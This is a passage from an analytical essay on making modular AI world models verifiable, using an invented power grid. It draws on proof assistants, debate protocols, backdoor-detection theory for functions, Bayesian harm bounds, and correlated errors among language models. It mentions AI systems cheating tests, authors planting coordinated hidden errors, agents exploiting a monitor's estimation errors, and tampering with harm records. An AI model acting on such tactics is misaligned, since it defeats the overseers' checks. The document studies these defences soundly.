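This argument only works if the system starts in a safe state, so it provides no assurance when operators restart a grid after a blackout, with voltage and frequency both far from normal. It also needs a delay, and some relations in a grid have none. For example, the current entering a junction must equal the current leaving it at every instant. Modellers can put all such relations into one module, but in a large transmission network that module could exceed any reasonable size limit. Otherwise they have to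 prove separately that the circle has a solution within the safe range.

If the grid's operator logs every quantity at the boundaries, the critic can also look for when a guarantee first failed. Every guarantee had held until then, so every module's assumptions had held too, and the module whose guarantee failed first must be wrong. One log could then replace all ten questions. But this works only for guarantees without exceptions, because a single failure doesn't refute a claim that failures happen less than once in 10,000 hours.

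### What proof assistants rule out

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. In Lean, one of the best known, a small part called the kernel accepts a theorem only if each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that an AI system would find it much harder to cheat such a kernel than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

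The recipe for obfuscated arguments doesn't work under these conditions. The author defends a false claim F with two statements, A and "A implies F", one of which must be false. Lean would require proofs of both, and a false statement has no proof if the kernel and its axioms are sound. The author can still reach F by adding the false statement as a premise, but everyone can then see it. Alice would likewise have to prove that no interval contains a factor, or list that as an assumption.

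If every deductive step is checked, an error can therefore remain only in the definitions, the premises or the checker. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple wants the trusted part of the checker to be small, and suggests using an interactive theorem prover such as Lean to verify the verifiers. If each module of the grid model rests on five factual premises, there are 5,120 premises. Even if the proof had a billion steps, a critic could search only the premises, and it would need 13 questions if it could tell whether any group of them contained a false one.

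A definition can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Lean's standard mathematics library defines any number divided by zero as zero, which simplifies many proofs. Suppose the grid model defines a relay's failure rate as the number of recorded failures divided by the number of hours in service. A new type of relay has zero recorded failures and zero hours in service, so its failure rate is zero. Lean would accept a proof that this relay meets its limit of 1 in 10,000, although nobody has observed one in use.

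Premises can also contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. If the current in a line never exceeds 800 amps according to one module but is at least 900 amps on winter evenings according to another, an author could prove that blackouts are impossible. Critics can guard against this by asking for an example that satisfies all the premises at once. The grid's records from last year should satisfy them, and if they don't, at least one premise is false.

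### Which functions can hide a change

The rules so far concern how modules fit together, but what a module may contain also affects how easily a critic can find errors in it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* for functions that answer yes or no. An attacker changes a function to give a different answer on one randomly chosen input but the same answer on almost all others. A detector then receives either the original function with an ordinary random input or the changed function with the affected input. It can read the function's complete description and must determine which pair it has received.

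If the detector has unlimited computing power, its chances of success depend almost entirely on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of functions allowed. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If every allowed rule has the form "the relay fails below a certain temperature", the VC dimension is 1, because no such rule allows the relay to fail at −5°C but work at −10°C. If the class includes every possible rule for a thousand temperatures, the VC dimension is 1,000.

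A low VC dimension helps because a function's answers on other inputs largely determine its answer on the input being checked. The detector takes random samples of the function's answers, uses them to predict the answer on that input, and repeats this many times. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the detector reports a change. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible error rate is proportional to the VC dimension multiplied by the share of inputs affected, up to 50%, the error rate of guessing. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the change affects one input in a billion, the error rate is around one in a million, ignoring constant factors. If the change can affect one input in a thousand, the guaranteed error rate is little better than that of guessing.

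This method can take exponentially long. A faster detector exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples, because the detector can use the learning method to make its predictions. For some classes, detection is even easier than learning.

Decision trees are the clearest example. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. The detector only has to count the tests an input goes through and report a change if there are too many. If every input is equally likely, a leaf 30 tests deep receives about one input in a billion. Even in a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches a leaf that deep is less than one in a million. A change that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf, so the detector can catch it by counting tests. The check takes no longer than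 running the tree once.

Under two cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient detector can do noticeably better than guessing on general circuits of logic gates. Circuits of moderate size can perform any computation that a program can do in moderate time. The first assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that a circuit can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits it came from. It is still unknown whether efficient detection is possible for shallow circuits, in which signals pass through relatively few gates.

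For the grid model, the negative result is a reason to restrict which programs a module may contain, even if they are all readable. How a module's author writes a function also matters. The paper gives Thomas Read's example of two equivalent ways to write a formula. In one, the part that matters for a single rare input is almost never active, so it is easy to notice. In the other, every gate regularly receives every combination of inputs. Requiring modules to use a standard form could make the unusual part visible, if somebody can find a suitable form.

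The detector in these theorems has an easier task than the grid's critic, because it is given the suspicious input to judge, while the critic would have to think of the cold night on its own. The theorems also concern a correct function that someone has deliberately changed in a random place. Nobody has a correct version of the grid model, and its errors could be unintentional and affect many inputs. The depth test could also flag an accurate branch for a rare condition that matters for safety, such as relays at −20°C after a week of freezing rain, and removing that branch would make the model more dangerous.

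The paper's most useful lesson for the grid may be about how models are built. Someone with the builder's secret key could easily detect the change that nobody can detect from the finished circuit alone. Christiano and colleagues therefore call for research into versions of the problem where the detector knows more about how the function was built. A critic might find it impossible to check a finished relay module submitted on its own, but easy to check the same module with a full record of its construction.

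### ARIA's modelling languages

A modular grid model would need a language that can express all its parts. Engineers use differential equations for continuous change, Markov processes for random events, Petri nets for processes that run side by side, and hybrid automata for equipment that switches between modes. A large grid involves all of these. Ammann wants the Safeguarded AI programme to create a common foundation that lets people write models in any of these languages and combine them, because choosing only one would limit what the programme could model.

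The foundation is supposed to handle finite and infinite sets of states, deterministic and random behaviour, and uncertainty with or without known probabilities. The programme is betting on category theory, the mathematics of how things combine, because circuits, Petri nets and program structures can all be treated as diagrams that follow rules of composition. The assume-guarantee paper belongs to this work. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the basis of SQL databases.

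Ammann's theory teams have to define the syntax and exact meaning of languages for world models, specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates, in a single document about as long as a dissertation. In August 2026, 15 of the 22 theory projects were active and the rest had closed. Other teams are building a database for the models. It would store a theorem only with a proof, and keep a record of abandoned branches as well as successful ones. When two people's changes conflicted, it would identify the constraint they violated. Together, these features would provide much of the record that a critic needs, though Ammann doesn't present them as a remedy for obfuscated arguments.

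In late 2026 the programme had a budget of £59 million and was due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann had taken over as director from Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. The programme's applications had shifted from physical systems to cybersecurity. It was putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. It had dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems, though the first-round projects could finish. One team had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built a library of mathematical models of its processes.

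The programme was also accepting new cybersecurity proposals. Ammann's call is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions. A separate team then tries to break the software. According to the ARIA interview, Dalrymple's favourite early test case was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, but it avoids much of the difficulty of modelling a grid. Source code describes most of what software does, so a model of software needs relatively few measurements, while a model of a grid's relays on a cold night needs many. Researchers will probably learn more from the programme about AI-written proofs and specifications than about whether anyone can divide a model of the physical world into parts that a critic can judge separately.

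### What a restricted model gives up

The main objection is that following these rules may make a model's predictions less accurate. Each contract replaces a detailed calculation with a limit, and the limits have to be cautious. Suppose a large blackout requires ten failures in a row, and each contract allows for a true probability up to 20% higher than the model's estimate. The verifier has to assume that all ten are 20% higher, which multiplies the risk by about 6.2. If the model's best estimate is 1 in 5,000 a year, the proven limit is about 1 in 800, and the verifier rejects a controller that is probably five times safer than the specification requires.

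Approximations inside a module have a similar effect. A verifier often has to group a continuous range of states into a finite number of cells. If it groups line temperatures in steps of five degrees, it has to treat a line at 71°C as if it were at 75°C. Smaller steps give tighter limits but take more computation. In a reply to a reader of *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple acknowledges this trade-off and says he doesn't expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. He hopes powerful AI systems will find proofs that avoid dividing the whole model into cells.

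A restricted model may also cover less of the world. Operators call each other during a storm, customers react to prices, and a rumour can change how much electricity a city uses. An author who can't describe such behaviour with short contracts and measurable quantities has to leave it out, or allow for every possibility and accept a looser limit.

Ammann recognises a related limit in scientific modelling. She suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness for subjects such as the climate, epidemics and the economy, where the causes are uncertain and the evidence is varied. That would help scientists find contradictions in a large model. But a consistent model can still be false, so a safety proof that relied on consistency alone would be much weaker.

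These losses probably vary greatly in size. Electrical equipment comes in separate units with meters between them, so a grid is a favourable case if one leaves out the people who run it. Large models tend to lose their modular structure as people extend and adjust them, so keeping to the rules could take a lot of work.

An operator could use a restricted model and still keep a better forecast. A neural network trained on all of the grid's records might predict outages more accurately, because it can use patterns that nobody has put into a contract. The verifier could prove safety in the restricted model, so the proof wouldn't depend on the network being right, while the critic compares the two models' predictions. If the network predicts far more failures on cold nights than the restricted model does, the critic has a good reason to start with the relays.

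## The case for tolerating flaws nobody has located

Neither a better debate protocol nor a stricter modelling language guarantees that critics will find every flaw in the grid model. Engineers often manage without such a guarantee. Grid operators already plan for the sudden loss of any one major line or generator, without knowing which it will be. A regulator could treat the model the same way and ask how many flaws it can contain before its safety claim no longer holds.

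### Claims that survive a wrong part

The stability measure ρ from prover-estimator debate offers one answer to this, because it limits how much a claim can amplify small chances of error in the subclaims that support it.

Suppose a claim has n supports and fails only if at least t of them fail. In the most damaging pattern, t supports chosen at random fail together. Each support then has a t/n chance of failing, while the claim is certain to fail, so ρ is at least n/t. It is also at most n/t. If each support fails with probability at most ε, the average number of failures is at most nε, so the probability that t or more supports fail together is at most nε/t. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't state the formula ρ = n/t, but it follows from their definition. If a claim needs all its supports, t = 1 and ρ = n.

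Take the grid's 1,024 modules again, divided into quarters over five levels. With d levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. A critic that picks at random among q subclaims at each level needs about q^d. They don't apply this to world models, but the arithmetic for the grid is simple:

| Subclaims that must fail, out of four | ρ | Debates needed, roughly | Fewest wrong modules that can make the claim false |
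|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4 | 243 |

If every subclaim has to hold, debate does no better than random search. But if a claim at any level fails only when at least two of its four subclaims fail, the top claim is false only when at least 32 modules are wrong. A critic opening modules at random would then have at least a 1 in 32 chance of hitting a flaw each time, and 95 attempts would find one with 95% probability. The judge would still have to recognise the flaw.

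This margin costs money, since a city that needs three transmission lines on a cold night has to build a fourth. The claim that the list of modules is complete has no spare support. One such level doesn't ruin the whole argument, since a level with a ρ of 4 above four levels with a ρ of 2 gives 4 × 16 = 64 debates. But spare lines don't help if the missing module describes something that disables all of them.

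A low ρ makes flaws easier to find, but it doesn't by itself make the claim more likely to be true. Suppose each of four supports has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the claim fails if two of them are. If the errors are independent, the claim fails about 0.06% of the time. If they coincide in the worst possible way, it fails 2% of the time, which is twice the risk of relying on a single support. Redundancy therefore reduces risk only if the supports tend to fail separately.

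### Models that overstate what can happen

An author can also build the margin into the model by making it over-approximate the world, which means that everything that can happen in the world can also happen in the model. The model may also include events that could never happen in the world.

Many errors stop being flaws when a model gives a range of values and the verifier proves its result for the whole range. Suppose the grid model allows a repair crew to take anything from ten minutes to six hours, and the verifier proves the blackout limit for every time in that range. The author doesn't need to know how long repairs usually take. The proof fails only if a crew takes more than six hours, so a critic has to check one boundary instead of the whole distribution of repair times.

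Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal version for models that simplify the world. Each real state corresponds to one or more simplified states, which might record how many relays failed but not which ones. The simplification is sound if the model allows a matching step for every step the real system can take. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people by sets of possible behaviours, partly because an interpretable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to artificial general intelligence.

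The drawback is easiest to see with dependent failures. Suppose the grid has forty districts, each with a 1% chance of losing its relays on a very cold night, and a large blackout follows if ten or more fail together. If the districts fail independently, the chance of a large blackout that night is about 6 in a trillion. If any pattern of dependence is possible, the chance could be anything up to the bound from the previous section, nε/t, which is 40 × 1% / 10, or 4%.

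A verifier that assumed independent failures would approve almost any controller here, and one that allowed for any pattern of dependence would approve almost none. With five cold nights a year and a yearly blackout risk limit of 1 in 1,000, the second verifier would approve a controller only if each district's relays failed on fewer than 1 cold night in 20,000. The operator could try to meet that standard, perhaps by heating the relay cabinets, or could collect evidence that rules out the worst patterns.

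Dalrymple and colleagues expect a single system to combine precise models of the engineered parts with much looser models of social behaviour. They answer the complaint that the world is too complex to model by arguing that any strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is a fair reply to someone who proposes another strategy, but the beliefs in the world model could still be wrong.

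### The worst theory that remains plausible

A wide range of possible outcomes doesn't distinguish the likely ones from the unlikely ones. If the verifier instead assigns probabilities to several rival models, it can use the evidence to decide how cautious to be. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound the risk of an action when nobody knows which model is right.

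Bengio and colleagues start with a committee of wise people whose different theories of the world all fit the data equally well. One unknown member is right. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, that member could be outvoted. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, the true risk can't be higher. This is extremely cautious, so Bengio and colleagues weight each theory by its posterior probability, which is its probability given the data. A theory that fits the data badly eventually loses its influence.

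Suppose the grid's operator is considering three theories on a cold evening:

| Theory of relay failures | Posterior probability | Blackout risk tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Relays fail independently | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cold disables many relays together | 9% | 1 in 50 |
| All relays share a software fault | 1% | 1 in 2 |

The weighted average of the three risks is about 0.7%. If the third theory is true, that figure is too low by a factor of more than 70.

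In the main theorem, the operator makes a shortlist by ranking the theories from most to least probable and keeping each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. The highest risk on the shortlist is the bound. With an α of 5%, the software theory drops out and the bound is 1 in 50. With an α of 0.5%, it stays in and the bound is 1 in 2.

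The guarantee depends on α and on the true theory's prior, which is its probability before any data. Misleading data can lower the true theory's probability, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the shortlist forever and the true risk never exceeds the bound. If the three theories have equal priors, an α of 5% allows a failure rate of just over 15%, and an α of 0.5% allows one of just over 1.5%.

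This result holds even if conditions change over time. Bengio and colleagues give a simpler rule for observations that are independent and all come from the same source. The operator picks the theory with the largest product of probability and harm, which is the software theory in this example. After enough data, that theory's risk estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

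These rules work even if nobody locates a flaw. The operator may believe the independent-failure model almost completely, but the cold-night theory still limits what the controller may do. Records from ordinary days don't remove that limit, because both theories predict ordinary days equally well. The cold-night theory becomes less likely only when cold nights pass without joint failures. A lack of evidence about rare events therefore leads to caution, whereas relying on a single best model can lead to error if the model is wrong about them.

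Bengio and colleagues also consider theories that past observations cannot distinguish. For example, one theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records it. Their predictions agree as long as the recording works. With a small enough α, the shortlist probably includes both theories. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, an AI system could then avoid tampering even if it has never happened before.

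They tested the rules on a small simulated problem. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with random rewards, and the episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. Ten unknown yes-or-no values determined the average rewards, which gave 1,024 possible theories. When α was close to 0, the rule rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. When α was close to 1, the agent exploded often, and the rule usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions. At values in between, the rule did about as well as averaging over the theories.

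Part of the difficulty is that α has to shrink as the number of theories grows. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000. With a million, α has to be below 1 in 20 million, and the operator has to take seriously any theory that still has a tiny share of the probability. Among so many theories, one will often predict disaster. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting excess caution as an open problem.

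They also note that computing the probabilities and searching for the worst plausible theory could be too slow for theories as large as a full explanation of the data. An AI system that estimates them will make errors, which the agent it supervises might learn to exploit. They hope to find bounds that need only partial theories, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong before taking a risk.

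The most serious condition is that the true theory must be on the list from the start. If nobody has thought of the shared software, the theory that includes it has a prior of zero, and no amount of data can raise it. The probabilities then concentrate on whichever listed theories best match the observations. A theory can match thousands of ordinary days very closely and still be badly wrong about the night that matters.

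### What tests can establish

Tests can reveal failures whose causes nobody imagined in advance. If relays fail together in a trial, the operator learns of the problem even if no theory predicted it. The difficulty is running enough trials.

A system that fails each trial with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent trials. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that p is no higher than about 3/n. At that confidence, a bound of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The same formula gives only about 63% confidence in that conclusion. They add that the conclusion could stop being true if other drivers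 got used to the cars and became more aggressive around them.

The grid's specification allows one large blackout in 1,000 years, so testing it directly would take about 3,000 years without one. Testing the parts can be faster, but by less than it seems. To show that each district's relays fail on fewer than 1 cold night in 20,000, the operator needs 60,000 results without a failure. Forty districts with five cold nights a year provide 200 results a year, so the test would take 300 years. That assumes the districts are separate trials, but the same cold night affects them all. If each night counts as one trial, the test would take 12,000 years. A laboratory could chill 1,000 relays on sixty occasions and get 60,000 results within months, but these would include only sixty trials of anything that affects every relay in the room at once.

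The same problem arises with software whose failure can kill people. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't feasibly measure how reliable such software is. A common standard for critical aircraft systems is one failure in a billion hours. Testing against that standard would take three billion hours, or more than 300 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

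Engineers have often hoped to avoid this by running two or more separately written programs. If each of two programs fails once in 30,000 hours and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 900 million hours. Testing the two programs separately takes only 90,000 hours each. But Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates. Testing it directly would require watching for joint failures for about 2.7 billion hours. They also find the informal arguments for independence too weak to treat it as an axiom.

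Dalrymple and colleagues would continue testing after deployment. Monitors would look for signs that the world model was inaccurate, and a trusted backup system would take over if they found any. The backup has to bring the system to a safe state, because switching off the controller of a moving car or a power grid is itself dangerous.

They also suggest verifying the AI system for a limited period at a time. If the chance of error in each hour is one in a million, as before, the chance of error in a single day is 0.0024%. But over 365 separate days this adds up to 0.9%, the same as for a full year, so shorter periods help only if the monitors catch errors between one day and the next. The monitors might catch a slow change in demand that way, but they would have had only minutes to respond on the night when forty relays failed within an hour.

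### Shared errors

Margins, rival models and backup programs lose most of their value if the same mistake affects all of them. Suppose four supports each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and the claim fails if two of them are. If the errors are independent, the claim fails about 6 times in 100 million. If a tenth of the errors affect all four supports, it fails about 1 time in 100,000, roughly 170 times as often. Adding more supports can't reduce that rate, because the shared errors affect the new ones too.

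Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1984 test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at two universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, a task that came from an aerospace company. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

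All 27 programs were right on at least 99% of the tests, 23 were right on more than 99.9%, and six never failed. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Even if each program had failed on 1% of the tests, independently of the others, the chance of eight failing together on any of the million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level, in a passage quoted on Jack Ganssle's embedded systems blog.

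They had suspected this, because some parts of a problem are harder than others and people tend to make the same mistakes there. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent the faults that caused joint failures.

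The experiment was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of the method of misrepresenting their work. The experiment also used only one task, and many of the programmers were undergraduates. But *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Hatton's partial replication, which used a different task, didn't find independence either.

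Language models appear to share errors at least as readily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. The second pattern is more worrying because an operator would naturally choose the best models available, and those may be the most alike in their mistakes.

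*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. Some of the agreement on wrong answers comes from the questions, since one tempting wrong option can attract otherwise dissimilar models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each pair's agreement with a baseline that reflects how often other models choose the same wrong answer to the same question.

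Forecasting is closer to what a world model does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models' errors are equally large, a correlation of 0.77 means that averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be 53%. GPT-4o is an old model, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives no reason to expect newer models' errors to be more independent.

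None of these studies measured errors in world models. But if the pattern carries over, three AI systems asked to write rival grid models could all assume that relays fail independently, and the operator might take their agreement as strong evidence. Wang and colleagues also warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that a world model's value as an evaluator depends on its independence from the system it evaluates, and that shared data and internal representations can make both fail together.

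The judge can also share the author's errors. In the argument where two of four subclaims must fail, a critic that chooses at random still has a good chance of picking a false one, however the errors are correlated. But a judge that learned from the same textbooks as the author may accept the false subclaim.

### Why shared errors don't settle the matter

Redundant systems can be worth having even if their failures aren't independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* credits Hatton with showing that several versions of a program can still provide useful gains in reliability. In the earlier calculation, where a tenth of the errors were shared, the claim was still about ten times less likely to fail than a single support. But the operator can't multiply the supports' failure probabilities together and report the result as a bound.

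A better use of several versions of a program is to stop when they disagree, which doesn't require knowing which one is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two separate programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their results differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and backup procedures let the crew land safely. On a Swedish railway, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

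The figures for Colombian law look much better for a rule of this kind. The majority of the 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. If an operator acted only when all 15 agreed, the models could mislead the operator on at most 1.6% of the questions. Bengio and colleagues' committee likewise needs only one member to be right, because it takes the highest estimate of harm. The drawback of requiring unanimity is that the weakest of the 15 models can stop the operator from acting. The exam also always listed the right answer among the options, whereas someone building a grid model has to think of the shared software without being prompted.

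An operator can also look for supports that are unlikely to share an error. Four language models with different prompts probably won't provide them, and it isn't enough for the models they write to look different. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that differences in the syntax or meaning of AI-written programs don't reveal whether the programs fail independently. A cold chamber, a maintenance engineer and a statistical analysis of old outages are more promising because they would go wrong for different reasons. But if an AI system planned the chamber tests and chose the outage records, its blind spots could reappear in all of them.

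A dishonest author could make errors coincide on purpose, like the bank that concentrated its bad loans in a few products. Margins make this harder but don't prevent it. A single error is enough to overturn a claim that depends on every module being right. To overturn a claim that still holds after one failure in every group of four, the author has to plant at least 32 coordinated errors in the grid model, and each one gives a critic another chance to find something wrong.

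Some protection can come from outside the model. The specification concerns blackouts that cut off more than a million customers. Suppose mechanical switches divide the grid into islands of at most 400,000 customers whenever the frequency falls too far. Such a blackout would then require three islands to lose power at once. A very cold night might still cause that, and the switches themselves might share a defect. But a few dozen simple switches are far easier to examine and test than 1,024 modules, and they would work the same way whether the error that triggered them was in the relay module or in something nobody had modelled.

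## Whether errors stay inside one part of a model

The case for modular models depends on a critic being able to judge one part of a model without examining the rest. That would be hard if errors in different modules cancelled each other out, or if failures arose only when several modules acted together. Nobody has built a world model on the scale of the invented grid and had critics search it, so the best evidence comes from climate models, engineering accidents and records of software bugs.

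### Climate models and tuning

A general circulation model simulates the atmosphere and oceans. Its equations for the large-scale movement of air, water and energy come from well-established physics. Clouds, turbulence and other processes too small to calculate directly have their own sub-models, called parameterisations, which approximate their overall effect. Specialists in different fields write the different parts, so in principle a critic could check each part separately.

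The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that scientists can't use this structure to trace errors. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasons. The sub-models influence each other throughout a run, so the output comes from their interaction and can't be divided between them. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy modularity". Modellers also add kludges, clumsy fixes that improve the whole model at the time but have no justification outside it. The kludges become hard to remove because other parts come to depend on them. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that assessing any sub-model independently becomes impossible, a particularly vicious form of Duhem's problem.

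Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, puts more weight on tuning, which means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches observations. In his simplified example, one parameter controls how much moisture the air takes up. Scientists hold all the other parameters fixed and choose the value that gives the right cloud cover or rainfall in the whole model. If another sub-model is wrong, the moisture parameter will partly make up for it. A cloud scheme typically has more than two dozen parameters, most of which have no clear physical meaning.

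The same thing could easily happen in the invented grid. Suppose forty relays fail on a bad winter night and each takes three hours to repair, for a total of 120 relay-hours of outage. The relay module predicts only twenty failures, so the author tunes the repair module to six hours per repair to get the right total. Both modules are now wrong, but the total matches the records. If a critic corrects only the relay module, the total doubles to 240 and the model appears to get worse. The error still matters because a large blackout depends on how many relays fail together, and the model predicts only half the true number.

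Climate scientists face a version of this problem when they improve a sub-model. According to Lenhard, a new cloud scheme with a better theoretical basis takes years to develop and then has to compete with an older scheme that is already well tuned.

Lenhard thinks the problem affects simulation in general. In quantum chemistry, formulas with many adjusted parameters predict very well, but chemists struggle to explain why. He also visited a laboratory where engineers were simulating an absorption column, a tall steel vessel used in chemical processing. They relied on commercial modules that they knew were poor but whose code they couldn't see, so they changed their own code to offset the faults. If the supplier repaired those modules, the engineers' corrections would presumably introduce errors.

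Lenhard and Winsberg's evidence from practice comes from projects that compare climate models. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which began in 1989, gave 31 modelling groups the same sea temperatures and ice cover. Its organisers hoped to learn which sub-models caused each model's strengths and weaknesses, but their review ten years later conceded that many errors remained unexplained. Later projects postponed this goal or largely dropped it.

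### Errors that climate scientists have traced

O'Loughlin replies that the comparison projects are the wrong place to look for evidence about a single model. AMIP's models differed in many ways, and no one person knew how all of them worked. Tracing a disagreement between two such models would be hard even if each model's developers understood their own model completely. O'Loughlin also points out that AMIP led to 26 diagnostic projects, several of which found sources of error.

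In one of these, Gleckler and colleagues (1995) studied 15 models whose results implied that the ocean carried heat northward in much of the Southern Hemisphere, the wrong direction. They suspected the models' treatment of clouds, because models were known to disagree about how clouds affect radiation. When they replaced the models' figures for this effect with observed ones, the implied flow was towards the South Pole.

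Scientists have also diagnosed errors by changing one model repeatedly. Scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran their model nearly 300 times to find out why new emissions data made its surface temperatures too high, and traced most of the change to the cloud components. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes another error in the same family of models. It caused no visible trouble in the standard simulations, but the model became unstable when scientists simulated the last ice age. The instability disappeared when they restored the previous version's sub-model for cloud particles, and they found wrongly specified particle concentrations in the new sub-model.

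The ice age case is the closest parallel to the relay flaw because both errors stay hidden until conditions become much colder than usual. The climate scientists could put back an older sub-model that still worked with the rest of their model. A critic of the grid model would also need an older sub-model that still works with the rest of the grid model.

Experts can also suspect the wrong component. Sengupta and Boyle (1997) compared four models that had started from the same code. Three of them shared a scheme for convective clouds, which form when humid air rises. These three did not have similar errors, although the shared scheme had made that seem likely. Differences in how the models treated land and radiation apparently mattered more.

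These examples refute the claim that nobody can trace an error in a complex model to a component. They don't show how often such tracing succeeds, because O'Loughlin chose successful cases and nobody has counted the failed attempts. Some of the diagnoses are also tentative. The two sides are closer than they appear. Lenhard now says holism comes in degrees, and O'Loughlin and colleagues, who include climate modellers, accept that fuzzy modularity limits what anyone can trace.

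In most of the successful diagnoses, scientists could change or replace one component while leaving the others alone. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed, as a "first law of climate modeling," that scientists should make no more than one change to a model at a time if they want to understand cause and effect. The groups in AMIP could hardly have followed this law, because each had built its model separately.

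For simulators that learn from data, the evidence is a few cases. One neural network for weather forecasting became unstable when it ran for more than about ten days. Its developers suspected a component called the Fourier transform, which treats the Earth's surface as flat and so fails at the poles. They replaced it with a version designed for spheres, and the network stayed stable for up to a year. O'Loughlin and colleagues reasonably count this as tracing an error to a component, but the component was a step in the calculation and didn't represent a part of the weather. A critic of the grid model, by contrast, has to find which part of the grid the model describes wrongly.

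Some newer designs make it harder to trace an error to one part of a model. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, describes hybrid systems that predict future events and actions jointly, which makes the boundaries between prediction, evaluation and action less explicit. The survey treats how to attribute errors as an unresolved question in parts of the field.

### Accidents without a broken part

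An error can also lie in how modules interact. Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that many accidents happen even though every component meets its specification. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost during its descent in December 1999.

The lander had sensors in its legs to detect the ground, so that the software could shut off the descent engines after touchdown. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and tests had shown that the jolt could make the sensors briefly signal contact. This was normal for the sensors, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. Investigators had no data from the final descent, but the most probable explanation is that the software stored the false signal and shut off the engines when it began to act on the sensors at about 40 metres. The lander would then have hit the ground at roughly 80 kilometres an hour.

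A critic who examined the legs, the sensors and the software separately could have approved all three, but the error was still confined to the connection between the sensors and the software. A contract for the sensors would have had to guarantee that they never signal contact in the air, and the test records would have shown that this was false. Interaction accidents are therefore a reason to write contracts that cover all of a component's possible outputs, including those during brief events its designers consider harmless. They don't show that a critic must search every combination of modules.

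### How many conditions a failure needs

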